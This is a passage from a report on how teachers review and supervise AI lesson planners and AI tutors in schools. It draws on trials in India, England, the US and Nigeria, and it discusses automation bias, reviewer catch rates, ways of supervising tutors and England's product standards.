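### Shiksha Copilot

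The most detailed record of what reviewers change comes from India. *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) studied a lesson assistant that government schools in Karnataka used from December 2024 to March 2025. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with retrieval from the state's textbooks. The review was divided roughly as in the table. First, 23 curators, who were experienced teachers and student teachers with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, corrected the lesson plans. Then 1,043 teachers in 757 schools adapted copies of the corrected plans for their classes.

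The curators worked in stages. The model drafted the learning objectives for a lesson and a curator corrected them. The model then wrote the plan from the corrected objectives, and the curator checked it one block at a time, where a block is a single activity, explanation or set of questions. The team fine-tuned a second model to translate the finished plan from English into Kannada, the state's main language, and a Kannada-speaking curator checked the translation.

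In English, the curators changed 314 of 7,744 blocks, or 4.1%. Seven in ten of these changes were only to formatting, so curators changed the content of about 92 blocks, or 1.2%. Multiple-choice questions were a common problem, especially in mathematics, where the options included wrong or repeated answers. The objectives needed much more work. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the model listed basic definitions and left out types of mirror and how images form. One curator thought correcting the objectives took an expert, but an ordinary teacher could find the two or three things to change in the resulting plan.

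In the 26 Kannada plans that Dennison and colleagues analysed, by contrast, curators changed 94.4% of the blocks, and nearly all of these changes concerned the language. The translation was often too literal, and it sometimes used a similar but wrong term, for instance in place of "multiplication". In mathematics, which has many words that people seldom use elsewhere, curators changed 99% of the blocks. Today's models would probably translate better, but a ministry should not assume that a low correction rate in one language will hold in another, even for the same lesson.

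The 4.1% also can't be read as an error rate, because only one curator checked each plan and the curators' individual rates of change ranged from 0% to 16.67%. The variation between curators was almost four times as large as the variation between subjects. The records don't show whether a curator who changed nothing had received good plans or hadn't looked very hard.

The classroom teachers' edits are even harder to interpret, because a saved plan is weak evidence of what happened in the classroom. Teachers made about 5,500 copies of the plans and edited only 1.5% of them on the platform. Dennison and colleagues do not believe the teachers accepted the rest uncritically. Their interviews suggest that experienced teachers mostly changed lessons in their heads and rarely had time to record the changes, while newer teachers kept closer to the written plan. Many copies also served as paperwork,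 since the authorities require a written plan for every lesson, and 61% of users made all their plans in one sitting.

Teachers did notice that some "beginner" material was too hard, because it assumed number skills that a Grade 6 class was still learning. A curator who had never met the class could hardly have known this.

### Half a coin, and a lesson on circles

In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Southern Methodist University in Texas and their partners watched teachers correct AI drafts. The researchers asked seven American mathematics teachers to use GPT-4o to rewrite textbook problems around their pupils' interests, such as food, sport or music. The teachers made 143 problems, which their 521 seventh-graders then worked on.

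After the first drafts, the teachers sent 415 further prompts to improve them. Walkington and colleagues sorted these by purpose, and one prompt could have several:

| What the teacher wanted to correct | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Unrealistic numbers or quantities | 92 |
| A situation the pupils would not recognise | 64 |
| Wording that was hard to read | 27 |
| The difficulty or clarity of the mathematics | 16 |
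| Inappropriate or biased content | 9 |

Teachers who used ChatGPT to rewrite maths problems seldom had to correct the mathematics, probably because the model was rewriting sound problems rather than inventing new ones. Some of their corrections dealt with unrealistic details. One teacher pointed out that nobody can have half a coin. Another had to ask for a driver who obeyed the speed limit, after ChatGPT turned a problem about a plane into one about a car and apparently kept the plane's speed. A third changed a shopping list because 12-year-olds don't buy curtain rods. Most of the teachers' other prompts added brands, celebrities or games that the class would know.

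The best-known example from this research is a suggestion to use Minecraft in a lesson on circles, radius and diameter. In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, published by the education news site EdSurge in November 2026, Aniefuna points out that the game's world consists of blocks and has no true circles. A reviewer has to know both the game and the geometry to see the fault. Teachers who lacked this kind of knowledge sometimes asked ChatGPT questions such as whether children still like Takis, a brand of crisps. ChatGPT was right about the crisps, but using a model's answers to review its own draft is not really a check.

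These teachers worked under better conditions than most. They had two hours of training that covered bias, reading level and cultural relevance, and researchers watched them and asked for their reasons. Even so, Walkington and colleagues warn that involving a teacher does not guarantee that the teacher will check the output, or check it effectively. They cite earlier studies in which teachers struggled to find mistakes in problems written by language models.

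Pupils reported few faults. When asked whether a problem got anything wrong about their interest, they gave 446 answers, of which 13 pointed to something in the situation and five to a number. The teachers may have already removed most of the faults, or pupils may not expect word problems to be realistic.

### Two trials of lesson planning

Two randomised trials in England compared teachers who used AI for planning with those who did not or who used other tools. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools, commissioned both trials, and NFER, a research organisation, evaluated them.

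Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, report on a ten-week trial with 259 science teachers of Years 7 and 8 in 68 schools in the summer term of 2024. Schools were randomly assigned either to use ChatGPT with an online guide or to plan without any generative AI. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time, according to NFER. Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group, a saving of 25.3 minutes (31%). According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a panel of experts who did not know which resources came from ChatGPT saw no difference in quality. The foundation gives the finding on time saved a "high" security rating, its measure of confidence in a finding, but says only that quality "did not appear to be affected".

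In the autumn 2025 Aila trial, independent teachers also judged the quality of resources from both groups and found those from the Aila group no worse, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. However, the Aila group used the tool for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and the comparison group was free to use other AI. Both groups probably used some AI, so the result doesn't show how lessons made with AI compare with lessons made without it. Official records list the model behind Aila as GPT-4o (*Oak National Academy*), though Oak may have changed it before the trial.

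Aila cut planning time by a quarter although teachers used it for only 7% of lessons. It is meant for planning lessons from scratch, which takes much longer than adapting an old plan, so those few lessons may account for a large part of the week's work. The teachers also reported their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, which may have affected the result. The saving of 49 minutes a week is far smaller than the figure Oak gave at the launch. Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant* reported a saving of about three and a half hours a week, based on qualitative research with around 60 teachers.

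Neither quality result measures how many faults teachers missed. A panel that judges whole sets of resources could rate those made with and without AI equally good on average even if one AI-made quiz in ten had a wrong answer in the key, particularly if quizzes made without AI had wrong answers too. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes the next trial, which will run in English colleges from February to May 2027 and collect lesson materials from around half of the teachers. If the evaluators also counted factual errors and wrong answers in those materials, schools would learn much more about whether teacher review works.

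### Automation bias

The main reason to doubt teacher review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes two kinds of error it can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by copying a wrong answer key. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a teacher might not notice that no question on a ten-question quiz requires pupils to explain their reasoning, because the quiz looks complete.

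No experiment seems to have planted faults in AI-made lessons and counted how many of them practising teachers caught. The closest is *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested tutors and members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Some participants saw an AI's suggestion, which was sometimes wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw only the suggested answer were wrong 66% of the time on average, and lay participants 75.5%. People who saw no suggestion did significantly better on those questions, so the wrong suggestions misled the people who saw them.

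Expertise helped a little, but not in every version of the experiment. When the AI gave written reasons for its suggestion, tutors and lay people did not differ significantly. Lesson assistants that explain their choices may therefore make a wrong answer more convincing if the explanation is fluent.

The other evidence comes from outside education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias in aviation and medicine, and an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. Both conditions are common in schools. Replacing a faulty question takes effort, and Oak National Academy quotes a teacher who has "faith" in Aila because it draws on Oak's own lessons. The teacher has a good reason for this trust, but it could still make mistakes easier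 to miss.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites earlier work in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed. If the same is true of teachers, those who gain most from an AI draft may be the least able to find its mistakes. The Aila trial found the greatest benefits among new teachers and those less confident in their subject, and Tes' *Oak’s AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) reports that newer teachers were more likely to create plans with the tool. Tired teachers in a hurry may also check less well, but research on time pressure in other professions is mixed.

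Some evidence also suggests that automation bias is weaker in real work than in the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Five of the nine that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. A teacher who has to use a quiz in class the next day has a strong reason to check it. The teachers in Walkington's study did not accept the first draft, although they were also being observed.

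Teachers can work through a quiz before looking at the answer key, and then compare their answers with it. This takes little extra effort and lets them form their own answers without the machine's suggestion, as the more accurate group in the tutoring experiment did. Suppliers could support this by hiding the key until the teacher has answered.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

The trials suggest that lesson assistants save teachers time even when checking is counted, at least in ordinary use. Critics argue that teachers who have to check everything might as well write the lessons themselves. But teachers with AI spent less total time preparing lessons, and that total should include whatever checking they did. In the trial of ConnectED in Vietnam, formal review at each stage added only about five to ten minutes to a lesson.

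But nobody required the teachers in the English trials to check thoroughly, so the savings might shrink if they did. By a rough calculation, a teacher who gives 25 lessons a week and plans 7% of them with Aila uses it for fewer than two, so a weekly saving of 49 minutes is almost half an hour for each of those lessons. If it takes four minutes to work through a ten-question quiz and another six to read the rest of the plan closely, the teacher still saves more than 15 minutes per lesson. This assumes that Aila caused the whole difference between the groups and that the teachers had done no checking before, but even half the saving would cover the extra work.

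The critics have a better case where AI adds a task instead of shortening one. In Walkington's study, each personalised problem took teachers about four minutes, or 40 minutes for a typical set of ten. The researchers had hoped that teachers would make four versions of each problem for pupils with different interests, which would have taken two hours and 40 minutes per set, but they soon found this unworkable. Without AI, the teachers would have used the textbook's problems as they were, with no extra planning time. The pupils rated the new problems at only about 2.5 out of 5 for interest, so it is doubtful whether the time was well spent, though the teachers may have learned something about their classes.

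Teachers can also save time on work that has little to do with teaching. Shiksha Copilot's users reported saving about two hours a week on planning. Much of this was probably paperwork, since a plan in the required format had taken 45 to 90 minutes and usually took less than 15 with the tool. Dennison and colleagues surveyed teachers before and after the pilot, with no comparison group, and only 406 of the 1,043 teachers completed both surveys. The two-hour figure also leaves out the curators' time, which a philanthropic grant paid for.

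Usage data can't be used to determine how carefully teachers check AI-made materials. Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms*, report that 2,891 teachers in 12 Washington State school districts used the assistant Colleague AI between September and December 2025, mostly for planning, in sessions of about 18 minutes. Frequent users more often followed up on the AI's replies, which suggests that they revised its drafts. But the log doesn't record whether a teacher reads a worksheet closely after closing the window or prints it without reading it.

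### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose, as an invented example, that a group of schools uses a lesson assistant to make 200 quizzes, and 20 of them are flawed. If the teachers who review them catch 70% of the flawed quizzes, they send back 14, and the other six reach pupils.

A second reviewer who also catches 70% would find about four of the remaining six if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, so fewer than two flawed quizzes would reach pupils. In practice, though, some faults are harder to see, and both reviewers tend to miss the same ones. For example, half of the flawed quizzes might contain an obvious fault, such as a repeated option, which each reviewer catches 95% of the time. The other half might contain a subtle one, such as a second correct answer, which each catches 45% of the time. Each reviewer would still catch 70% overall, but about three flawed quizzes would reach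 pupils.

| How the two reviewers' misses are related | Caught by the first | Caught by the second | Reach pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 14 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Both find the same faults difficult | 14 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Both miss exactly the same faults | 14 | 0 | 6 |

In general, the share of faults that two equally good reviewers both miss is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across faults. The average here is 0.3. In the second case, the miss rate is 0.05 for obvious faults and 0.55 for subtle ones, each 0.25 away from the average, so both reviewers miss 0.3² + 0.25², or about 15%, of the 20 flawed quizzes. A second reviewer of the same kind catches fewer additional faults when the faults differ more in difficulty.

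The second check also finds too few flawed quizzes to justify the time it takes for everyday quizzes. At four minutes each, the first reviewers need just over 13 hours to check 200 quizzes, or a little less than an hour for every flawed one they find. Checking the remaining 186 takes the second reviewer more than 12 hours. That is about three hours for each flawed quiz found if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, and over four hours if both find the same faults hard to spot.

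It makes more sense to choose a second reviewer whose knowledge differs from the first reviewer's. In Shiksha Copilot, subject specialists checked the content before class teachers judged the level. A colleague who teaches the same subject to the same year may be the most convenient second reviewer, but is also the most likely to miss the same problems as the first.

Some developers use AI for the first check. In Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues' *FACET* (2026), a worksheet tool for mathematics, one part of the system writes the worksheet and another evaluates it before the teacher accepts, changes or rejects it. The evaluator receives only the worksheet and a description of the pupil it is for, so the reasoning used to write the worksheet cannot influence the evaluation. But both parts run on the same model, GPT-OSS 120B, and may well make the same mistakes. Seventy teachers assessed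 the quality of sample worksheets. Their assessments show whether they liked the worksheets, but not how many faults each check removed.

Teachers also still have plenty to do after an automatic first check. In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), teachers refined 46 problems that AI checkers had already reviewed and made 179 changes, nearly four per problem. In 48 of these changes, they adjusted the topic to suit their pupils, which an AI checker can't do well without knowing them. Teachers may also check less carefully once they know a machine has approved a quiz. If that lowered their catch rate from 70% to 50%, the automatic check would have to remove at least 40% of the flawed quizzes to keep the number reaching pupils at six.

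A second human reviewer is easiest to justify for material that many classes share. Teachers in Karnataka made 1,480 copies of the 26 curated Kannada plans, an average of 57 each, compared with about four copies of each English plan. If the only curator of one of those Kannada plans misses a wrong term, the mistake could reach dozens of schools, so an extra hour spent on the plan could improve lessons in all of them.

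## How can a teacher oversee an AI tutor while pupils use it?

An AI tutor writes its replies during the lesson, so a teacher cannot check them beforehand, as they could a worksheet. If thirty pupils each receive one reply a minute, the teacher has two seconds to read each one. A 40-word reply takes ten seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, so the teacher could keep up with at most six pupils while doing nothing else.

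There are four main ways to supervise a tutor under these conditions:

| Form of supervision | What the teacher does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each message | Reads every draft and can change it before the pupil sees it | Mistakes the teacher overlooks |
| Alerts | Steps in when the software flags a conversation | Anything the software doesn't recognise as a problem |
| Summaries and samples | Reads reports or some of the transcripts, usually after the lesson | Faults outside the sample, and any harm done before the teacher reads it |
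| Restrictions set in advance | Chooses the topic, the mode and the amount of help | Wrong or confusing replies that keep to the rules |

Most products combine several of these forms. Only approval guarantees that a person sees each reply before the pupil does, but it also takes the most time.

### Approving every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which people approved everything the AI wrote. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform for schools. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. It used LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had fine-tuned for teaching.

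Pupils worked through short sets of multiple-choice questions and received help if they got the first question in a set wrong. A randomly chosen group of 91 pupils received a written hint that matched their wrong answer, while the other 74 chatted with a tutor. In each session, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write alone or supervise LearnLM. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers with long experience, and they had to revise each of LearnLM's drafts until they would have been satisfied to send it themselves.

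LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. That share rises to 76.4% with the messages in which they altered only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or replace an emoji. Half of all the changes affected 59 characters or fewer. Tutors adjusted the pace in 44% of the changes, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described a typical reaction: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Tutors adjusted the tone in another 20% of the changes.

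After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten. They found nothing harmful and five factual errors, which the LearnLM team reports as 0.1% of all drafts. The review left out drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, so the number of errors they missed is unknown. Automation bias would make tutors more likely to miss errors, particularly after a long run of good drafts.

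The learning results were good:

| Pupils who… | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the set right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning, because pupils had no help with that question. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true difference) of −1.4 to +12.4. The team estimates a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. Its lead over written hints is much more certain. The same pupils switched between human tutors and LearnLM from one session to the next, so the trial cannot show the effect of using either for months.

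No pupils used LearnLM without a supervisor, so we don't know how well it would have done if the tutors had not changed a quarter of its messages. It also had an easier task than most AI tutors, because the platform supplied the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Google and Eedi are both suppliers in England's Pioneers Programme, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

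A second trial should provide more evidence on lasting effects. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week study of 1,525 pupils in ten secondary schools, with a standard mathematics test as the outcome. The study's registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, gives 31 August 2026 as the end date, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

A tutor can also approve AI replies by choosing from several. With Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* compares with LearnLM, a human tutor sees three suggested replies and can pick one, edit it or ask for more. In a trial with 1,000 American elementary pupils in spring 2024, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was nine points for pupils of the less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Choosing between three drafts may keep a tutor more alert than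 approving one, but it also means more reading.

### From one tutor to a whole class

Eedi's tutors worked online, taught one subject and had no class to manage, and the platform showed them what each pupil had got wrong. A class teacher also has to explain the task, keep order and help pupils whose tablets freeze. The trial added adults to the lesson, whereas most schools would buy an AI tutor because they don't have enough staff.

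In the trial, LearnLM drafted about 49 messages per pupil over seven weeks of one-hour lessons, or about seven per pupil per lesson. At that rate, a teacher approving every message for a class of 30 would have to review roughly 210 drafts an hour, or one every 17 seconds. LearnLM drafted far fewer than one reply per pupil per minute, partly because pupils got help only after a mistake and human tutors took some of the sessions alone.

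Suppose a teacher needs ten seconds to read a draft and another 30 seconds to change one, and changes a quarter of them, as the tutors did. Each draft then takes 17.5 seconds on average, so 210 drafts would fill the hour. If each pupil received one reply per minute, the class would need nine people to approve them all.

Fourteen of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was support for several pupils at once. However, the tutors switched between supervising and writing replies themselves in the same lesson, so the team could not measure how many conversations one person can safely supervise. A ministry would need that number to estimate the cost of such a service.

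Groot, of Eedi, suggests a cheaper arrangement in an article republished by KION, an American broadcaster. The AI would act as a "front line" tutor, and a person would take over when a pupil derailed the conversation or had a misconception that the AI could not correct. This would probably be affordable, but the trial did not test it. The person would see only the conversations that the software passed on, and the 11% of drafts in which tutors adjusted the pace during the trial would have gone out unchanged.

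### AI tutors without a person behind them

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reports that teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), evidently about the same study, adds that one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. Other tools may do better, but a teacher who checked this one only for mathematical errors would have found little wrong with it.

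*Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (Downes, 2026) summarises a separate randomised experiment that Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan ran at an English sixth-form college. Students aged 16 to 18 worked on hard mathematics questions with a human tutor, an AI tutor or an ordinary internet search. They reported finding the work easier with the human tutor. This does not show that they learned more, but Ennion and McLellan suggest that an AI tutor may keep students engaged without giving all the support a person can. Downes thinks human tutors may be better at motivating and challenging students.

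These findings fit the LearnLM trial better than the headlines suggest. Pupils in that trial did at least as well with AI as with human tutors, but a person corrected the pace and tone of the AI's messages before pupils saw them. If pace and tone are what AI tutors get wrong, a company such as Third Space Learning, which defines AI tutoring as copying good human tutoring as closely as possible, still has the hardest part of that copying to do.

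### Alerts

Alerts let a teacher ignore most conversations and attend to a few. Under England's product safety standards, which are guidance and not yet law, software should alert staff when a pupil seeks harmful content or discloses something that suggests a risk to their safety. High-risk alerts should go to the school's safeguarding lead within an agreed time. The Department for Education also expects products to detect signs of distress, including sudden use at night and repeated refusal to end a session.

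Even accurate software produces many false alarms when it checks so many messages. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 1,200 replies in a lesson, there will be 12 false alarms, about one every three minutes. If two conversations need an adult and the software catches both, 12 of the 14 alerts will be false. That may be acceptable when a child's safety is at stake, but a teacher who got alerts this often about possible confusion over fractions would soon stop reading them.

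Alerts about learning are more reliable if they are based on something the software can observe directly, such as a wrong answer. Eedi's platform alerted its team of tutors whenever a pupil got a question wrong. In a class of 30, the threshold would have to be higher, perhaps three wrong answers in a row on the same topic.

Alerts based on pupils' conversations with the tutor also miss pupils who don't talk to it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Although 96% of pupils tried it at least once, the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

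Use can be much lower still. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study in which pupils were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for two 30-minute sessions a week, some alone and some with a trained helper. They averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another, according to LA School Report. When supervising live, many teachers may therefore first need to notice who isn't using the tutor at all. Software can easily report this, since it records which pupils have made a mistake and then not asked for help.

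### Summaries and samples

A summary lets a teacher review a lesson in a few minutes by listing, for example, the topics each pupil practised and the questions most of them missed. It comes too late to stop a bad reply from the tutor, but the teacher can use it to change the next lesson. Eedi contrasts two trials of its own platform. In the successful trial, teachers used the platform's data in class, for example by starting the next lesson with the homework question that pupils had answered worst. In the unsuccessful one, only 33% of teachers used the platform in class, and most did no more than set homework.

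A larger English trial points the same way, though it tested a different kind of product. Maths-Whizz chooses activities to match each pupil's level and gives teachers live reports (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Whizz Education*). The Education Endowment Foundation reports that, across 63 primary schools, pupils assigned to use it made one month's extra progress on average and used it for about 32 minutes a week. The trial cannot separate the effect of the reports from that of the extra practice.

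Summaries describe pupils' work, so a teacher who wants to know what the tutor told pupils has to read transcripts. Suppose a class receives 600 replies in a lesson and six of them contain a wrong explanation. A teacher who reads 20 replies chosen at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the six. If the teacher reads 20 replies from each of ten such lessons, the chance of seeing at least one wrong explanation rises to 87%, but by then pupils will have read about 60 of them.

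The teacher can do better by choosing which replies to read. Suppose 100 of the 600 replies came just before a pupil got a question wrong, and four of the six faulty replies are among them. Reading 20 of those 100 takes the same three minutes or so and gives a 60% chance of finding a fault. This only works if the software links each pupil's answer to the reply before it, which a plain list of conversations doesn't do.

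### Restricting the tutor in advance

Restrictions on an AI tutor take almost none of the teacher's time during the lesson. With Singapore's Learning Assistant, for example, the teacher writes the tool's prompts, and it steers pupils back to the task. The best-known evidence for restrictions is an experiment in Turkey in autumn 2023, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). The LearnLM team cites the experiment as evidence that AI tutors without teaching safeguards can harm learning.

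Nearly 1,000 high school pupils practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which gave full answers on request. Others had a restricted version, which gave hints instead. The rest had only their books and notes. Both chatbots used GPT-4. All pupils then took an exam without any help:

| Group | Marks in practice, compared with no AI | Marks in the exam, compared with no AI |
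|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Restricted tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot got good practice marks but learned less, so a teacher who saw only those marks would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot was helping them learn. Restricting the chatbot removed most of the harm, but pupils who used the restricted version did no better in the exam than those with no AI.

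The restricted tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot got the problems right only about half the time. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the hints and how much from the correct solutions. Models in 2026 rarely get such problems wrong, so an ordinary chatbot would mislead pupils much less often today. It would also do their homework more reliably, which could make cognitive offloading worse.

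In a more recent test of the same idea, the Tennessee schools set Khanmigo to coach pupils rather than give them answers. Pupils assigned to Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Oreopoulos and Low note that this is similar to the gain from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. The restriction did no apparent harm, but many pupils seem to have avoided the tutor because it answered their questions with more questions.

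Other trials have also had mixed results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one in which a little practice with an AI tutor may have helped struggling middle school pupils, and another in which an AI assistant reduced university students' engagement and lowered their grades.

### A teacher who leads the session

In an after-school English programme in Nigeria, teachers directed the AI sessions. The World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated the six-week programme, which ran in mid-2024 for pupils in their first year of senior secondary school. Pupils used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, usually two to a computer. The teacher introduced the topic, gave them a starting prompt and went round the room while they worked.

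Pupils offered the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who were not, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. This gain isn't comparable with the one in Tennessee, which was roughly a third as large, because the Nigerian comparison group had no extra English lessons. The Nigerian effect therefore includes the extra teaching time, the computers and the teacher as well as the AI. It is weak support for a chatbot used alone, although Leswell, who leads research at an English group of schools, cites the pilot as evidence of the potential of AI tutoring.

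The arrangement is still a useful model of supervision. Putting pupils in pairs halves the number of conversations, and two pupils who disagree about a reply are more likely to call the teacher over. Because everyone starts from the same prompt on the same topic, the teacher can try the prompt beforehand and will recognise an odd reply more quickly. This resembles ordinary classroom teaching, where a teacher walks round looking at a few exercise books at a time.

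### England's rules on hints and answers

England has written restrictions of this kind into its product safety standards. The Department for Education expects products for pupils not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. In particular, they should:

- start with hints or partial steps, and add detail gradually
- ask the pupil for a first step, or for an account of what they understand, before explaining
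- show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt"
- create "friction", or require a teacher's approval, before a pupil can switch from coaching or testing to a mode such as a writing aid, where full solutions are easier to get

Exceptions should be limited to specific cases, such as reviewing what pupils already know. For 2/3 + 1/6, a tutor following these rules might first ask how many sixths make two thirds. If the pupil answers "four", it could ask what to do next. It would show the whole sum only after the pupil had tried it.

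The rule on genuine attempts is hard to apply because the software can only use what the pupil types. A child who enters 3/9 may have thought for two minutes or may just want to get to the solution quickly. If the tutor accepts any answer as an attempt, pupils will soon learn to type a random number. If it demands an explanation each time, it will frustrate pupils who have really tried, as LearnLM did when it asked for reasons after the answer was right. Under the standards, suppliers should also avoid persistent questioning unless it has a clear teaching purpose, but suppliers decide when it does.

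The rule on changing modes doesn't guarantee the teacher any control, because a supplier can meet it by adding a small obstacle, such as an "Are you sure?" screen, without involving the teacher. If a product does require the teacher's approval, thirty separate requests would interrupt the lesson as badly as any other alerts. It would be easier for the teacher to set one mode for the whole class and make exceptions for individual pupils.

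Withholding worked examples may also slow beginners down. In experiments on algebra in the 1980s, the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that beginners often learned faster from studying solved examples than from solving the same kind of problem themselves. A pupil who has never added fractions with different denominators may not know how to start, and working from hints will then feel like guessing. The department's rule makes more sense for practice after a teacher has explained the method, so a school that follows it should avoid using the tutor to introduce new topics.

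### What an offloading report leaves out

Under the standards, products should track when pupils offload their thinking and report it to teachers. The signs include clicking a button to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in most of the answer, and asking the tutor to complete the task. Teachers should get data on how often pupils request this kind of help, how much of it the product provides, and how long each pupil uses the product.

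These reports could be useful. A teacher who sees that eight pupils revealed every solution on Tuesday would know that their homework marks mean little. But the reports measure what the pupil does, not whether the tutor is right. Take three imaginary pupils working on 2/3 + 1/6:

| Pupil | What happens | What the teacher sees |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | Tries the sum and explains her thinking. The tutor wrongly tells her to add the numerators and keep the larger denominator, which gives 3/6. She practises this for ten minutes | Ten minutes' use, no offloading |
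| Ben | Reveals a correct solution, reads it carefully and understands it | Offloading |
| Chloe | Gets the answer from another chatbot on her phone and types it in | A short session, no offloading |

Amina looks like the model pupil, although she is the only one who has learned something false. Harmful-content alerts would not catch the wrong explanation either, because it is polite and on topic. The department does not require suppliers to tell teachers about wrong explanations, or even about replies that pupils question. A teacher who relied on the required reports would probably find out about Amina's mistake from her next quiz, and might assume that she hadn't been paying attention.

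Products have to log every conversation, so the information needed to find the fault exists. If five pupils in a class start giving 3/6 as the answer to 2/3 + 1/6, or make the same mistake with other fractions, the software could group their answers and show the teacher the explanation each of them had just read. A supplier could also have a calculator check simple arithmetic before each reply goes out. This would have caught Amina's 3/6, but it would not detect a correct explanation that she couldn't follow.

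## What may AI do in official tests and marking?

A flawed question or a wrong mark in an official test is harder to undo than an AI tutor's bad explanation, which a teacher can correct in the next lesson. In England, awarding organisations may use AI to help write questions and check their markers, but not as the only marker of a pupil's work. Some US states let a machine mark first.

### Writing a test question

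Every official test has a specification that sets the number of questions on each topic, their difficulty and the type of thinking they should require. A specialist who needs a one-mark question on adding fractions can get twenty drafts from a language model in under a minute, but the stages after drafting take about as long as they did before.

Reviewers compare each draft with the specification. They work out the answer, look for other answers that deserve the mark, and settle the mark scheme. AI drafts also need to be checked for close matches with past papers, because the model may have reproduced a question that some pupils have practised. Using AI can also breach secrecy, because a specialist who pastes a draft into a public chatbot gives a live exam question to an outside company.

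Then pupils try the question. From a trial with about 1,000 pupils, like the final pre-test for England's Year 6 tests, statisticians can calculate three things:

- The share of pupils who get the question right shows how hard it is.
- The correlation between success on this question and the score on the rest of the test shows whether stronger pupils do better on it. If they don't, the answer key may be wrong.
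- A comparison of pupils from different groups with similar total scores shows whether the question is unexpectedly hard for one group.

Comparing groups is the main statistical check for bias, and it needs a lot of pupils. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 are still learning English, and the statisticians sort everyone into five bands by total score. In one band, 70% of 160 fluent speakers solve a word problem about fractions, but only 55% of 40 English learners do. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so this band alone is weak evidence of bias. If the same gap appears in all five bands, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Reviewers then have to decide whether the wording is needlessly hard or whether reading it is part of the skill the test should measure.

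Trialling questions on pupils limits how much time AI can save. If each trial booklet holds 40 questions and needs 1,000 pupils, trialling 4,000 AI-drafted questions would need 100,000 pupils. Most drafts would have to be rejected before any pupil saw them, and people would have to do this themselves or trust a model to do it.

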